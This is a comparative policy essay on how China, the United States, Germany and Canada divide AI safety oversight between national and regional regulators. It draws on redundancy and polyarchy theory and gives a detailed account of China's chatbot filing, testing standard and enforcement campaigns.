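# Centralized and Federal Oversight of AI Safety: China, the United States, Germany and Canada Compared

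## What do "centralized" and "federal" mean in AI oversight, and how can they be compared?

AI oversight is the work that public authorities do to keep AI systems safe. They write rules for companies, check compliance, and step in when a system causes harm. Countries give this work to different levels of government. In China, national regulators write the main rules and leave much of the enforcement to provinces and cities. The United States, Germany and Canada split authority between national and regional governments. These arrangements can be compared by how soon they find unsafe AI, how well they correct it, and whether a powerful national regulator spreads its own mistakes to the whole country. Americans are debating these questions now. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency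 statement, none of which is a statute. In January 2027 the debate moves to a Democratic-controlled House, where lawmakers are rewriting the leading bill to protect stricter state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

People describe the American states in two ways. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backs the bill, praised it for replacing a fifty-state patchwork with uniform standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the states laboratories of democracy, an old phrase for the idea that one state can try a policy while the others watch. Choosing between these descriptions requires evidence of what states do better or worse than a national regulator, and collecting that evidence requires definitions precise enough to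 use for counting.

### Four powers, several levels

Oversight is *centralized* when one national authority writes the rules and can overrule every lower one. A *federal system* is a country whose constitution gives regional governments powers that the national government cannot simply withdraw. A country can have both, because "centralized" describes how it regulates a particular subject and "federal" describes its constitution. The United States is a federation, for example, but its national government alone regulates the safety of airliners. American AI oversight would also become centralized if Congress passed a law with broad enough *preemption*, which means that a national law cancels or blocks regional laws on the same subject.

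Sun and Chen (2025) define the terms more broadly in *Destined for Balance?*. They call AI governance centralized when a few bodies, such as central agencies, hold the power, and decentralized when local governments, companies and research institutes share it. They add that most countries mix the two, which seems right. But their definition groups a provincial regulator with a software company, and the difference between them is large for safety because only the regulator can order others to stop.

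A national government is rarely a single authority either. Four central bodies jointly issued China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, assigned more than 100 tasks to more than 50 federal entities, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

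The breadth of an AI law also does not determine how centralized its oversight is. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, distinguish "horizontal" laws, which cover nearly all uses of AI, from "vertical" rules, which each cover one application. The European Union's AI Act is the leading horizontal law. Before it passed, they warned that the national regulators enforcing it might interpret it differently or lack the capacity to apply it. China's early rules were vertical, with one for recommendation algorithms and another for deepfakes, yet both required companies to register their algorithms in one central database.

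For this reason it helps to split authority into four powers: writing rules, inspecting (demanding documents, testing, investigating), stopping a product, and punishing. A country can put each at a different level, and the joints between them cost time. An inspector who may look but not stop has to persuade somebody else. A prosecutor who may punish but not stop arrives after the harm. For chatbots and other general AI services, the main holders of each power are roughly these:

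| Power | China | United States | Germany | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Central ministries, led by the internet regulator | Mostly states; no general federal AI law | European Union; Germany adds procedures | Parliament and provinces, mostly through privacy law |
| Inspecting | Provincial internet offices, then Beijing | State attorneys general; Federal Trade Commission | EU for general-purpose models; German authorities for most other systems | National and provincial privacy commissioners |
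| Stopping a product | Internet regulator, national or local | Mostly courts, in state or federal cases | European Commission for general-purpose models; German authorities for most other systems | Some provincial commissioners; the national one through courts |
| Punishing | Internet regulator and police | Mostly courts, in state or federal cases | European Commission for general-purpose models; German authorities for most other systems | Quebec's privacy commission; elsewhere mostly courts |

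In the United States, AI rules come largely from the states. Congress has stalled while states write laws on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, as Levy reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California, New York and Illinois already have safety laws for the most advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Germany's main rules come from the European Union, and an EU AI Office inside the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose models. In Canada, national and regional commissioners can run a *joint investigation*, a single inquiry in which each regulator applies its own law.

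Oversight in China is less tidy than the Chinese column makes it look, because inspection starts in the provinces. Under *filing*, a company must have certain AI services assessed and registered with the internet regulator before it releases them to the public, and the provincial office sees the application first. China is still the only one of the four countries where the central government can overrule the lower level in all four rows. In the United States, Congress can cancel a state's AI law, but it cannot order state officials to enforce a federal one. *Techno-Federalism* (2025), by the lawyer Jason Jia-Xi Wu, places this limit at the centre of modern American federalism.

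### Detection, correction and how to measure them

*Detection* happens when an authority able to act learns that an AI system has failed or is unsafe. If only a victim or a company knows, detection has not happened yet. *Correction* happens when somebody stops or fixes the unsafe system and the authorities also change the rule that let it through, because otherwise the next company would be free to repeat the fault.

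Five measures make it possible to compare one real failure with another:

1. Who noticed first: a user, a journalist, the company or a regulator?
2. How long did it take until an authority able to act knew?
3. How long did it take until a binding stop, meaning an order that the company had to obey?
4. How much of the market did the fix reach?
5. Did anyone publish the cause, and did the rule change?

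A voluntary pause does not count as a binding stop, because the company can end it at any time. It still protects people while it lasts, so an account of a case should record the dates of both the pause and any binding stop.

A quick ban does little to reduce overall harm if it covers few users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and a tenth of its users live in one region. The regional regulator bans it there on day 10, and the rest of the country follows on day 60. The average user is exposed for 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 days. A national regulator that bans the chatbot everywhere on day 40 does better, despite taking four times as long as the region. The regional route does better only if the early ban prompts the rest of the country to act before about day 43. The benefit of a state or province moving first therefore depends heavily on how soon the others follow.

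A regulator is a *single point of error* when nobody else is in a position to notice or undo its mistakes, so they last longer. A national authority is the obvious candidate, though a small state could become one if all the others copied its approvals. Adding regulators does not always help, because they may have a *shared blind spot*. If ten of them rely on the same company report and it leaves out a fault, all ten miss it. A danger is a *weakest-link risk* when everyone's safety depends on the laxest regulator, as happens when anyone can download a model released in the most lenient jurisdiction.

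### Why China against three federations is a poor experiment

Comparing delays in China with those in the three federations would not isolate the effect of centralization, because China differs from them in many other ways. Its press is not free. Its courts lack independence, and Wu notes that observers often regard them as part of the administration. The Communist Party has cells (internal party branches) in more than 92% of large companies, and in private firms these cells supervise the board.

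A delay in reporting AI harms to a central government can have several causes, and the length of the delay doesn't show which one is responsible. If a chatbot harmed people in a Chinese city and Beijing heard of it months later, centralization might explain the delay, because provincial officials could have had reasons to keep bad news from their superiors. It might equally be explained by censorship that kept a local newspaper from printing the story, or by weak courts that left victims unable to sue and make the company disclose its internal documents.

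The confusion can also make centralization in China look more effective than it is. If a Chinese regulator stops a service overnight, the speed may come from vague rules rather than a single chain of command. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan point out that some Chinese AI rules are so vague that they shift power from companies to officials, who can demand whatever changes they wish. An American state with rules that vague, and no independent court to review them, would probably be fast too.

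Sun and Chen score eight countries, including the United States, China, Germany and France, on how centralized their AI governance is. The score combines counts of national and local laws and strategies with the number of open AI models, datasets and developer communities. These last three stand in for transparency, on the theory that centralized governments prefer opaque systems. Using the score to test whether centralization leads to secrecy would therefore be partly circular, because the score already counts secrecy as a sign of centralization. Counting laws and strategies is also a weak measure of authority, because a government can publish ten AI strategies without giving anyone the power to take a product off the market.

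The study's main result is that countries with high incomes and strong research tend to choose decentralized governance, and that income and research matter more to the choice than the level of ethical risk does. Eight countries are too few to settle this. But if the result holds, federations may look better at oversight simply because they are rich and can pay for more inspectors.

Britain, France and Japan would make cleaner comparisons. All three are unitary states, where the national legislature can legally take back powers it has given to lower governments, and they have a free press and independent courts. If centralization by itself delays the discovery of failures, the delay should appear in these countries. France and Germany are an especially useful pair because both are under the same EU law and EU office.

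Comparisons within one country are better still, because press freedom and most of the legal system stay the same. A researcher can compare American states that require companies to report incidents with states that do not, or compare one place before and after the national government takes over a power. These comparisons can mislead, though, because companies choose where to launch, and a state that passes a strict law probably already had a more attentive government.

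None of this helps with failures that nobody reports. If one country has 100 failures and its authorities learn of 10, while another has 20 and its authorities learn of 16, the second looks worse on the published count even though it had a fifth as many failures. Sun and Chen's measure of risk has this problem because it relies partly on incidents that governments reported between 2017 and 2023, and they concede that the measure is rather subjective. Unreported failures also distort average delays. They have no recorded delay, so a country where only spectacular failures become public may have a misleadingly short average. The fairest cases to compare are those that were hard to hide anywhere, such as a car stalled in traffic, or those where one product failed in the same way in several countries at once.

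### Companies as a third regulator

Wu disputes the contrast itself, arguing that China and the United States started from opposite ends and are both moving toward fragmented regulation, in which technology companies act as co-regulators alongside national and local governments. Wu calls the result *techno-federalism*. In the United States, limits on federal power leave much of the work to states and companies. In China, the central government keeps overall control, but local governments have discretion in carrying out national policy and increasingly need private firms for technology and data. In both countries, companies exploit differences between jurisdictions, which puts pressure on officials who want their investment. Ordinary federalism rests on a constitution that assigns responsibilities. Nobody designed techno-federalism, and it is often unclear which body is responsible for which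 part of AI, and the companies' own norms fill the gaps.

In 2024 a court in Shenzhen began using a language model from a local company to recommend orders to judges, and Wu argues that courts which depend on such firms for updates and security give them leverage. Wu also cites research by the legal scholar Angela Zhang on the internet court in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city. In e-commerce cases from 2019 to 2021, the court upheld the platforms' own rules and enforcement decisions more than 98% of the time, and it held Alibaba's marketplace Taobao liable in only 1%. These results fit the idea of a company acting as a regulator, but they would also fit a marketplace whose rules were mostly reasonable. Disputes over online shopping are also very different from the problems a dangerous AI system would pose.

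Chun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about China by another route. They argue that regulation there appears centrally controlled but in practice relies on local innovation and competition between regions. So it is wrong, or at least badly incomplete, to describe China's system as Beijing giving orders and everyone else obeying.

Wu's own material also shows a limit to this convergence. In 2024 China's industry ministry lifted a 50% cap on foreign ownership of data centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, while adding a licence to vet the investors. This was a *local pilot*, a policy or technology that chosen cities or provinces try out with the central government's permission. The central government can withdraw that permission. California, by contrast, needs no permission to pass an AI law, and a president who dislikes the law has to win a vote in Congress or a case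 in court to overturn it. China therefore remains centralized under the definitions above, even if its cities have a lot of discretion.

Wu's argument does undermine the assumption that governments detect faults themselves. An AI company holds the logs and will often see a fault before any official does, so officials in both Beijing and Sacramento depend on what it tells them. In this respect the two systems may be more alike than their constitutions suggest, and both can miss faults that the company doesn't report. They differ in who can force the company to disclose what it knows and who can overrule a regulator that has accepted a bad answer.

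## Should many regulators catch more failures than one?

If one regulator accepts a company's bad answer, a second with its own powers may refuse it. The classic argument for paying for a second regulator comes from the political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). It opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem. Landau credited *redundancy*, which means having spare parts that can take over when one fails. He also defended redundancy in government, where reformers tended to see duplication as waste.

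The reformers' ideal was an organization whose units did not overlap, which works well as long as every unit does its job. But small risks of failure add up. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) calculates that a process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Backups make failure less likely. The blog Farnam Street quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two brake circuits, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail together only one time in a hundred. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) also quotes Landau's view that an organization with the minimum number of parts could not detect error at all.

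The economist Raaj Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, was more skeptical of borrowing from engineering. Perfect reliability requires an infinite number of parts and therefore an infinite budget. Officials, unlike brake circuits, also distort information when they pass it on and adopt each other's mistakes.

Since money is limited, the useful comparison is between one strong regulator and several weaker ones. Suppose a well-funded national regulator detects a given failure with probability 0.8, while three smaller regulators each detect it with probability 0.4. If the three work independently, they all miss it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so at least one detects it with probability 0.784, almost the same as the national regulator. Even this calculation favors the three, because it assumes that the product is sold in all their territories and that when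 one detects a failure, the other two find out.

### False alarms

Three regulators also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of safe products, the chance that at least one of them flags a particular safe product is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Requiring two of the three to agree would cure this, at a high price in missed failures. Take 1,000 AI products, of which 50 are unsafe, and give the strong regulator the same 5% rate of false alarms:

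| | One strong regulator | Three weak ones, any one can stop a product | Three weak ones, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe products stopped, out of 50 | 40 | 39 | 18 |
| Safe products stopped, out of 950 | 48 | 135 | 7 |

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off for managers who choose projects. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if a junior manager and then a senior one approve it. In a *polyarchy*, either manager can approve it alone. If the managers are equally error-prone in both, the polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones, so neither design is better in general. The polyarchy does better when managers seldom approve bad projects. If the "project" is an order to stop an AI product, states form a polyarchy when each can issue the order alone, as in the middle column of the table.

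Sah's work on committees suggests that regulators should act at the smallest number of flags at which acting has a positive expected value. In the example above, if exactly one of the three regulators flags a product, it has only a 14% chance of being unsafe, because safe products are so much more common. With two flags, the chance rises to 68%. Stopping a product on a single flag therefore makes sense only if letting an unsafe product through does at least about six times as much damage as stopping a safe one. That is easily true of a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon, but not of a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong opening hours for a shop.

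False alarms can also erode political support for having many regulators. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, notes that frustration with a federal system grows when the safeguards that stop its governments from exploiting each other punish too often. Complaints about a fifty-state patchwork of AI laws partly reflect a similar frustration. If companies keep running into conflicting state orders over harmless products, support for federal preemption will grow, and the country may lose useful state warnings along with the false alarms.

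### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. One reason was the common-mode error, a single fault that disables all the parts together. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains it with aircraft engines. A four-engine plane is less likely than a two-engine plane to lose all power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and bring the plane down.

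A shared blind spot has much the same effect on regulators. Suppose that gaps in company reports hide 30% of failures from every regulator. Then they can detect at most 70%, however many regulators there are. The strong regulator's detection rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the combined rate of the three weak ones falls from 0.784 to about 0.55. Ten weak regulators would reach about 0.70. Halving the blind spot would raise the strong regulator's rate to 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 without any new offices. A law that lets one regulator read a company's logs may therefore improve detection about as much as adding nine regulators who see only the company's summary.

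Extra regulators can also add dangers. At a nuclear site, any new guard might be working for the attackers. Ghaffarzadegan simulated this and found that security rose at first as the site hired guards, then fell before it reached the desired level. The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. A site that also hired supervisors might avoid the problem. But adding AI regulators carries a similar risk, because each office that holds the details of an unfixed security flaw could leak them.

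### Wrong rules

A regulator can also write a bad rule, and then even perfect inspection won't protect anybody. Suppose any AI rule has a 20% chance of being wrong. If one national authority writes the rule, there is a 20% chance that the whole country lives under a bad one. If ten states with equal populations each write their own rule independently, on average two get it wrong. Either way, an average of 20% of people live under a bad rule.

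The spread of outcomes is very different. The probability that all ten states are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, and there is only a 3% chance that at least half of them are. But there is just an 11% chance that all ten are right, compared with 80% for the national rule. Decentralization therefore makes a nationwide failure very unlikely while making it very likely that at least one state fails.

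Sah reaches the same conclusion by analogy with investing. If a fortune is split equally among several managers who pick investments independently, the average return is the same as with one manager, but returns vary less. Similarly, Sah argues, a highly centralized country may get a leader like Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew or one like Uganda's Idi Amin. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found that the quality of managers also varies more over time when fewer people appoint them, because each good or bad appointer affects more posts.

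Bigger swings do extra harm when one large failure is worse than ten small ones, as it often is. Sah points out that a society which falls below some threshold can take many years to recover, so a single terrible period may outweigh several good ones. If an AI failure hit only one state, hospitals, courts and engineers in other states might be free to help, but they would not be if it hit every state at once.

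Differences between states also make errors easier to see. Acquisition Talk notes that the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million per launch on average, and that nobody would have known a launch to low orbit could cost under $100 million if SpaceX had not built its own rocket. Similarly, if nine states require a safety test and the tenth does not, a higher accident rate in the tenth strongly suggests that the test prevents accidents. A single national rule allows no such comparison within the country, although other countries may provide one.

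State regulation can reduce people's average exposure to bad rules if it corrects them faster, even when state and national rules are equally likely to be bad. If that chance is 0.2, and a bad national rule lasts five years while a bad state rule lasts only two because neighbours expose it, a person's expected time under a bad rule is 0.2 × 5 = 1 year with national regulation and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 years with state regulation. The advantage disappears if states copy each other, because ten states that all pass the same model law will be right or wrong together.

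### Spillovers and the race to the bottom

In 1972, the economist Wallace Oates made a case for local government that doesn't depend on anyone making mistakes. *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) restates it as the claim that local provision of public goods is at least as good as central provision if there are no *spillovers* (effects on people in other places) and no economies of scale. This is because places differ. A snowy city and a desert city may want different rules for driverless taxis, and a uniform national rule would be too strict for one or too loose for the other.

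Both of Oates's conditions look doubtful for AI, because testing advanced models has large economies of scale and many AI harms cross borders. Central regulation also has a smaller disadvantage than in Oates's theorem, because a national regulator could write a rule that applies only on icy roads. *Optimal fiscal federalism* presents Oates's approach as a trade-off between needless uniformity under central control and spillovers under local control. But larger spillovers don't always strengthen the case for central control. Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, shows that they can narrow the gap between the two arrangements, depending on how much each spends.

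Spillovers also drive the *race to the bottom*, in which governments compete for business by loosening their rules until all of them have weaker rules than they would like. Suppose AI companies bring 10 units of jobs and tax revenue to whichever of two states has looser rules, or 5 to each if the rules match. Loose rules in one or both states cause 8 units of harm, split evenly between them. The first state to loosen gets 10 and suffers 4, so it ends with 6 instead of 5. Its neighbour loses its companies and still suffers 4, so it does better by loosening too. Each state then ends with 5 − 4 = 1 instead of the original 5.

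If all the harm stayed where the companies were, the first state to loosen would end with only 10 − 8 = 2, and neither state would have a reason to start. Competition between states therefore leads to a race to the bottom only if companies can move, officials badly want them, and much of the harm falls elsewhere. It's uncertain how easily AI companies can move, since they also need engineers and electricity. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) reports industry warnings that compliance costs will push development to less restrictive places. Companies would have a motive to say this whether or not they intended to leave, and officials who believe them may loosen the rules even if the threat is empty.

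### When one lax state is enough

The earlier calculation about wrong rules assumed that a bad rule hurts only the people who live under it, but with a weakest-link risk it hurts everybody. If each of ten states has an independent 20% chance of being too lax, the chance that at least one is too lax is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, compared with 20% for a single national rule. Separate state rules looked like a sensible hedge in the earlier calculation, but with the same numbers they now look much riskier than a single national rule.

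The outcome depends on whether a developer can serve the whole market from the lax state. It can if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. The states then form what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, because any one of them can approve a model for all. A further problem they identify with this design is that each manager receives some projects that the other has already rejected. A lax state should likewise expect to attract developers that its neighbours turned away.

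A robotaxi is different because it has to be on the street to do harm. If a strict state refuses a permit, its residents are safe from the car no matter what the neighbouring state allows. Chatbots fall in between. A state can order a company to stop serving its residents, and a company with revenue and staff there has good reason to obey. But users can disguise their location, and an anonymous developer abroad may ignore the order.

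Strict states can cause the opposite problem by blocking safe products. If a company sells one version of its product nationwide and releases it only when all ten states approve, a 5% chance of a mistaken refusal in each state gives a safe product a 40% chance of being blocked.

Weakest-link risk remains under national rules too, since a model published abroad is just as easy to download as one published at home. Centralizing oversight within one country helps most when the dangerous developers are in that country. For models that anyone can copy, only agreement between countries would remove the remaining risk.

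### Free-riding and expertise

Unlike brake circuits, regulators react to each other. A regulator that expects its neighbours to investigate may spend less on its own investigations. If the three weak regulators each cut back a little, so that each one's chance of detecting a failure drops from 0.4 to 0.3, together they detect 66% of failures instead of 78%. If each drops to 0.15, together they detect 39%, slightly less than the 40% that one weak regulator would detect alone at full effort.

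Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built a game-theoretic model in which several agencies can be less effective than one for this reason. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes something similar among lawmakers who can each veto a bill. Each lawmaker reads carefully only some of the time, so occasionally a bill passes that nobody has read carefully. If three reviewers each scrutinize half the cases at random, one case in eight gets no scrutiny.

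Unclear responsibility makes this worse even when nobody is trying to save money. Ghaffarzadegan connects Sagan's argument to the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to act when others could act instead. In an ambiguous situation, they also take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A state attorney general who hears odd reports about a chatbot might assume that the privacy regulator, the consumer agency and forty-nine other states would have acted if the problem were serious, and all of them could be assuming the same. Naming one office to lead each case would help, as long as the others keep the power to act if that office doesn't.

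In Ting's model, duplication is most useful when the agencies and the government have different goals, and less useful if even one agency broadly shares the government's goals. It can also become unnecessary when the government can take away an agency's powers. Beijing can do this to a negligent local office, while Washington can't do it to California's attorney general, so on this model Beijing needs fewer duplicate agencies. But the threat of losing powers only works if Beijing finds out about the negligence, and a second agency could help it do so.

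Expertise is probably the strongest argument for a central regulator. Suppose it takes at least 20 specialists to test an advanced AI model properly, and the country has 60 available. A national regulator can form three full teams. If ten states employ six specialists each, none of them can run a proper test, and combining their chances of detecting a failure is pointless because each chance is close to zero. Splitting the work also costs money. The US Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), says the risks of badly managed duplication include higher costs and inconsistent information about whether programmes work.

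A centralized system may also choose its people more carefully, because each post matters more. If that cut the chance of a wrong national rule from 20% to 10%, it would halve the average harm, which spreading the risk cannot do. Sah thinks the benefit has limits. The old Chinese civil service and Britain's colonial services both relied on rigorous selection, but candidates learn how to pass any exam, and selection criteria change more slowly than the skills a country needs. This is a concern in AI, where expertise from five years ago may already be out of date. A larger and more varied group of regulators is more likely to include somebody with the right background.

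Once somebody knows about a danger, a central regulator can usually organize a response faster than several regulators can. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) modelled a simple coordination problem and found that the centralized system coordinated its parts faster but handled communication errors less well. A national regulator can therefore issue a stop order quickly if the information it receives is accurate.

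A country doesn't need a federal constitution to get some of the benefits of duplication. The national regulator with 60 specialists could have its three teams test the same model separately, without seeing each other's results. A reader commenting on Acquisition Talk made a similar point, that the Pentagon's centralized planning gave the United States its nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, a very expensive form of redundancy. However, a central government can't easily make such teams independent of itself. They may disagree about a model, but the minister they all report to can overrule them.

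## How do China's central rules and local enforcement work together?

During filing, a provincial internet office and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, each review a new chatbot. Both belong to the same chain of command. After release, provincial offices do much of the enforcement. The CAC sets their priorities but depends on them for information, and they serve provinces that want their AI companies to grow.

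### From development to release

Suppose a company in Hangzhou is building a chatbot. While only its own staff use it, the company has nothing to file. The main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), exclude research that the public can't access, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. The company must file when it wants to offer the chatbot to the public in China and the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", meaning it could influence what many people think or help them organize. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly meets this test. Other authorities oversee a robotaxi's driving software because it doesn't meet the test, even though its mistakes can kill people.

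According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), older rules apply the same trigger to recommendation algorithms and to "deep synthesis", which includes artificial voices, images and virtual people. A chatbot company may therefore have to file its algorithm as well as its service.

The company first assesses the chatbot against a national testing standard, or hires a testing firm to do so. It then applies to the internet office of its home province, in this case Zhejiang. If that office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the CAC for a decision. After approval, the company must display the model's name and filing number where users can easily see them.

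The CAC (国家网信办) reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) that companies had completed 1,245 filings by 31 October 2026. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Foreign companies file too. In July, the CAC announced filings from seven providers of AI that runs on the phone itself, including Apple and Samsung, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所's bulletin *人工智能月刊* (2026).

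A company whose chatbot calls another company's filed model over the internet needs only to register the product with the local internet office, without a separate national filing. Local offices had registered 955 such products by the end of October 2026, up from 435 at the end of 2025. During those ten months, they registered slightly more products (520) than the CAC approved through filing (497).

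Filing is a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, because a chatbot needs approval from both local and central regulators. Registration has only one reviewer and relies on the assumption that a product is about as safe as the model inside it. That assumption is reasonable for a shop's chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. It's much weaker for an app that lets the same model read medical records or make payments, because these abilities create dangers that weren't present when the model's maker assessed it.

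### What the assessment tests

The testing standard took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), which includes the full list of 31 risks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but its introduction says it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval. Its drafters included a research institute of the police ministry and some of the companies that take the test, such as Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek.

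The assessor has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including harm to health | 7 | 20 | 140 |
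| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the assessor can distribute the other 870 freely.

Three of the eight risks in the first group are direct threats to the state: subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or China's image. The others are terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. Many countries would want to test for some of these, so the assessment is more than political censorship.

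The standard's list of 31 risks doesn't specifically mention cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or a model that escapes its developers' control. An assessor could include a question about bomb-making under terrorism, but the standard doesn't require one. It requires only 20 questions on the risk closest to physical injury, "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", compared with 50 on discrimination by region. The assessor must also build a library of at least 10,000 keywords, update it weekly, and cover every risk in the first two groups. The library needs at least 100 keywords for discrimination based on health, but the standard requires none for endangering somebody's health.

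To pass, a chatbot must have at least 90% of its sampled answers free of all 31 risks. Because the threshold applies to all the answers together, a chatbot can do badly on one risk and still pass. If a 2,000-question test contained 20 questions about health, the chatbot could answer all 20 dangerously and lose only one percentage point.

A separate test of refusals uses at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. A technical document from February 2024, on which the standard builds, required a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and heroes, along with subjects such as gender and health. A company therefore can't pass by blocking every question about politics and has to train the chatbot to give answers that officials will accept.

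The standard also requires companies to sample each source of training data before and after collecting it, and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It includes some cybersecurity duties, such as checking the model for hidden backdoors and watching for malicious inputs. These duties protect the chatbot from attackers, but they don't measure how much it could help somebody attack others.

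### What a review before release can catch

A review like this can catch common, predictable faults, such as a chatbot insulting an ethnic group or revealing personal information on request. The CAC's notice lists approvals but doesn't say how many applications it refused or sent back, so the number of faults the review catches is unknown. Even those figures could understate the review's effect, since a company that expects the test may fix faults before it applies.

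Rare faults are much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot gives lethal advice in one conversation out of 10,000. If 2,000 test questions were like ordinary conversations, the chance of seeing the fault at least once would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. With ten million conversations a day, the same fault would occur about 1,000 times. Questions designed to provoke the fault would be more likely to reveal it, but somebody has to think of it first. Even then, a single bad answer wouldn't fail the chatbot, because the pass mark is 90%.

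The chatbot also changes after approval. Under the standard, companies are to set up their own procedure for repeating the assessment after important updates. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded 133 new filings but only one change to an existing filing. Chinese companies update their models often, so most updates probably reach the public without a new national review. In its introduction to the translation, CSET also questions how enforceable the stricter requirements are when companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

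If both reviewers rely on the company's own assessment, they will also both miss any risk it leaves out. For example, if the company never tested whether its chatbot could write working malware, neither Zhejiang's office nor the CAC would find out from the application. Officials can run their own tests, which the standard is also meant to guide, but if they test only for the 31 listed risks, they are likely to miss the same problems.

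### Enforcement after release

If the review misses a fault, officials have to learn of it later. In June 2026 the CAC opened a national platform for complaints about AI, and Jiangsu province opened its own channel. Beijing's internet office combines tips with platforms' self-checks, routine patrols and automated screening, though automated screening works best on content that officials already know they want to remove.

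Much of the enforcement happens through campaigns, in which the CAC chooses the targets and provincial offices do most of the work. The campaign that began in April 2026 first targeted failure to file, weak content checks, missing labels on AI-generated content, and data poisoning (planting false material for models to learn from). By early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. The first phase of a similar campaign in 2025 removed about 3,500, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer. The increase may reflect tougher enforcement, but there were also many more AI products to find.

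That total is more than six times the number of filings and registrations combined, even by the end of October. The comparison is rough because some of the 14,000 may not have needed to file, and the bulletin doesn't give the number that failed to make a required filing. But it suggests that a large part of the market develops outside the review and that officials deal with it afterwards. App stores now do some of this work for officials. Huawei's store, for example, has added a check on whether AI services have filed and labelled their content.

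The second phase concentrated on harmful content. By early September, officials and platforms had removed more than 5.6 million items, penalized 49,000 accounts and acted against about 2,400 websites and apps, according to the CAC's account in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). The published cases include fake disaster footage, impersonated celebrities, videos harmful to children, chatbots that produced sexual content, and vulgar AI remakes of classic Chinese novels. This is partly safety work, since fake rescue footage can do damage in an emergency. But none of the published cases involves a cyberattack or an AI system acting on its own. The closest example in the campaign was a report that the developer MiniMax had blocked people from using its AI to write viruses and phishing software.

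Provincial offices differ more in their methods than in their targets. Zhejiang's office met separately with major platforms to discuss each platform's weaknesses. Guangdong's office called platforms to regular meetings and pressed the makers of several apps to fix violations. Chinese regulators often summon companies for talks like these instead of opening a formal case. Companies have good reason to cooperate because the same office will handle their next filing. If a company refuses to fix a product that breaks the rules, officials can warn or fine it, remove the app from stores, or close the service.

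These powers could make correction very fast, but the published totals don't include the dates of the first complaint and the final order, which are needed to measure its speed. The totals also count a chatbot that endangered children alongside a website that was missing a label, so a large number of removals doesn't necessarily mean a large reduction in harm.

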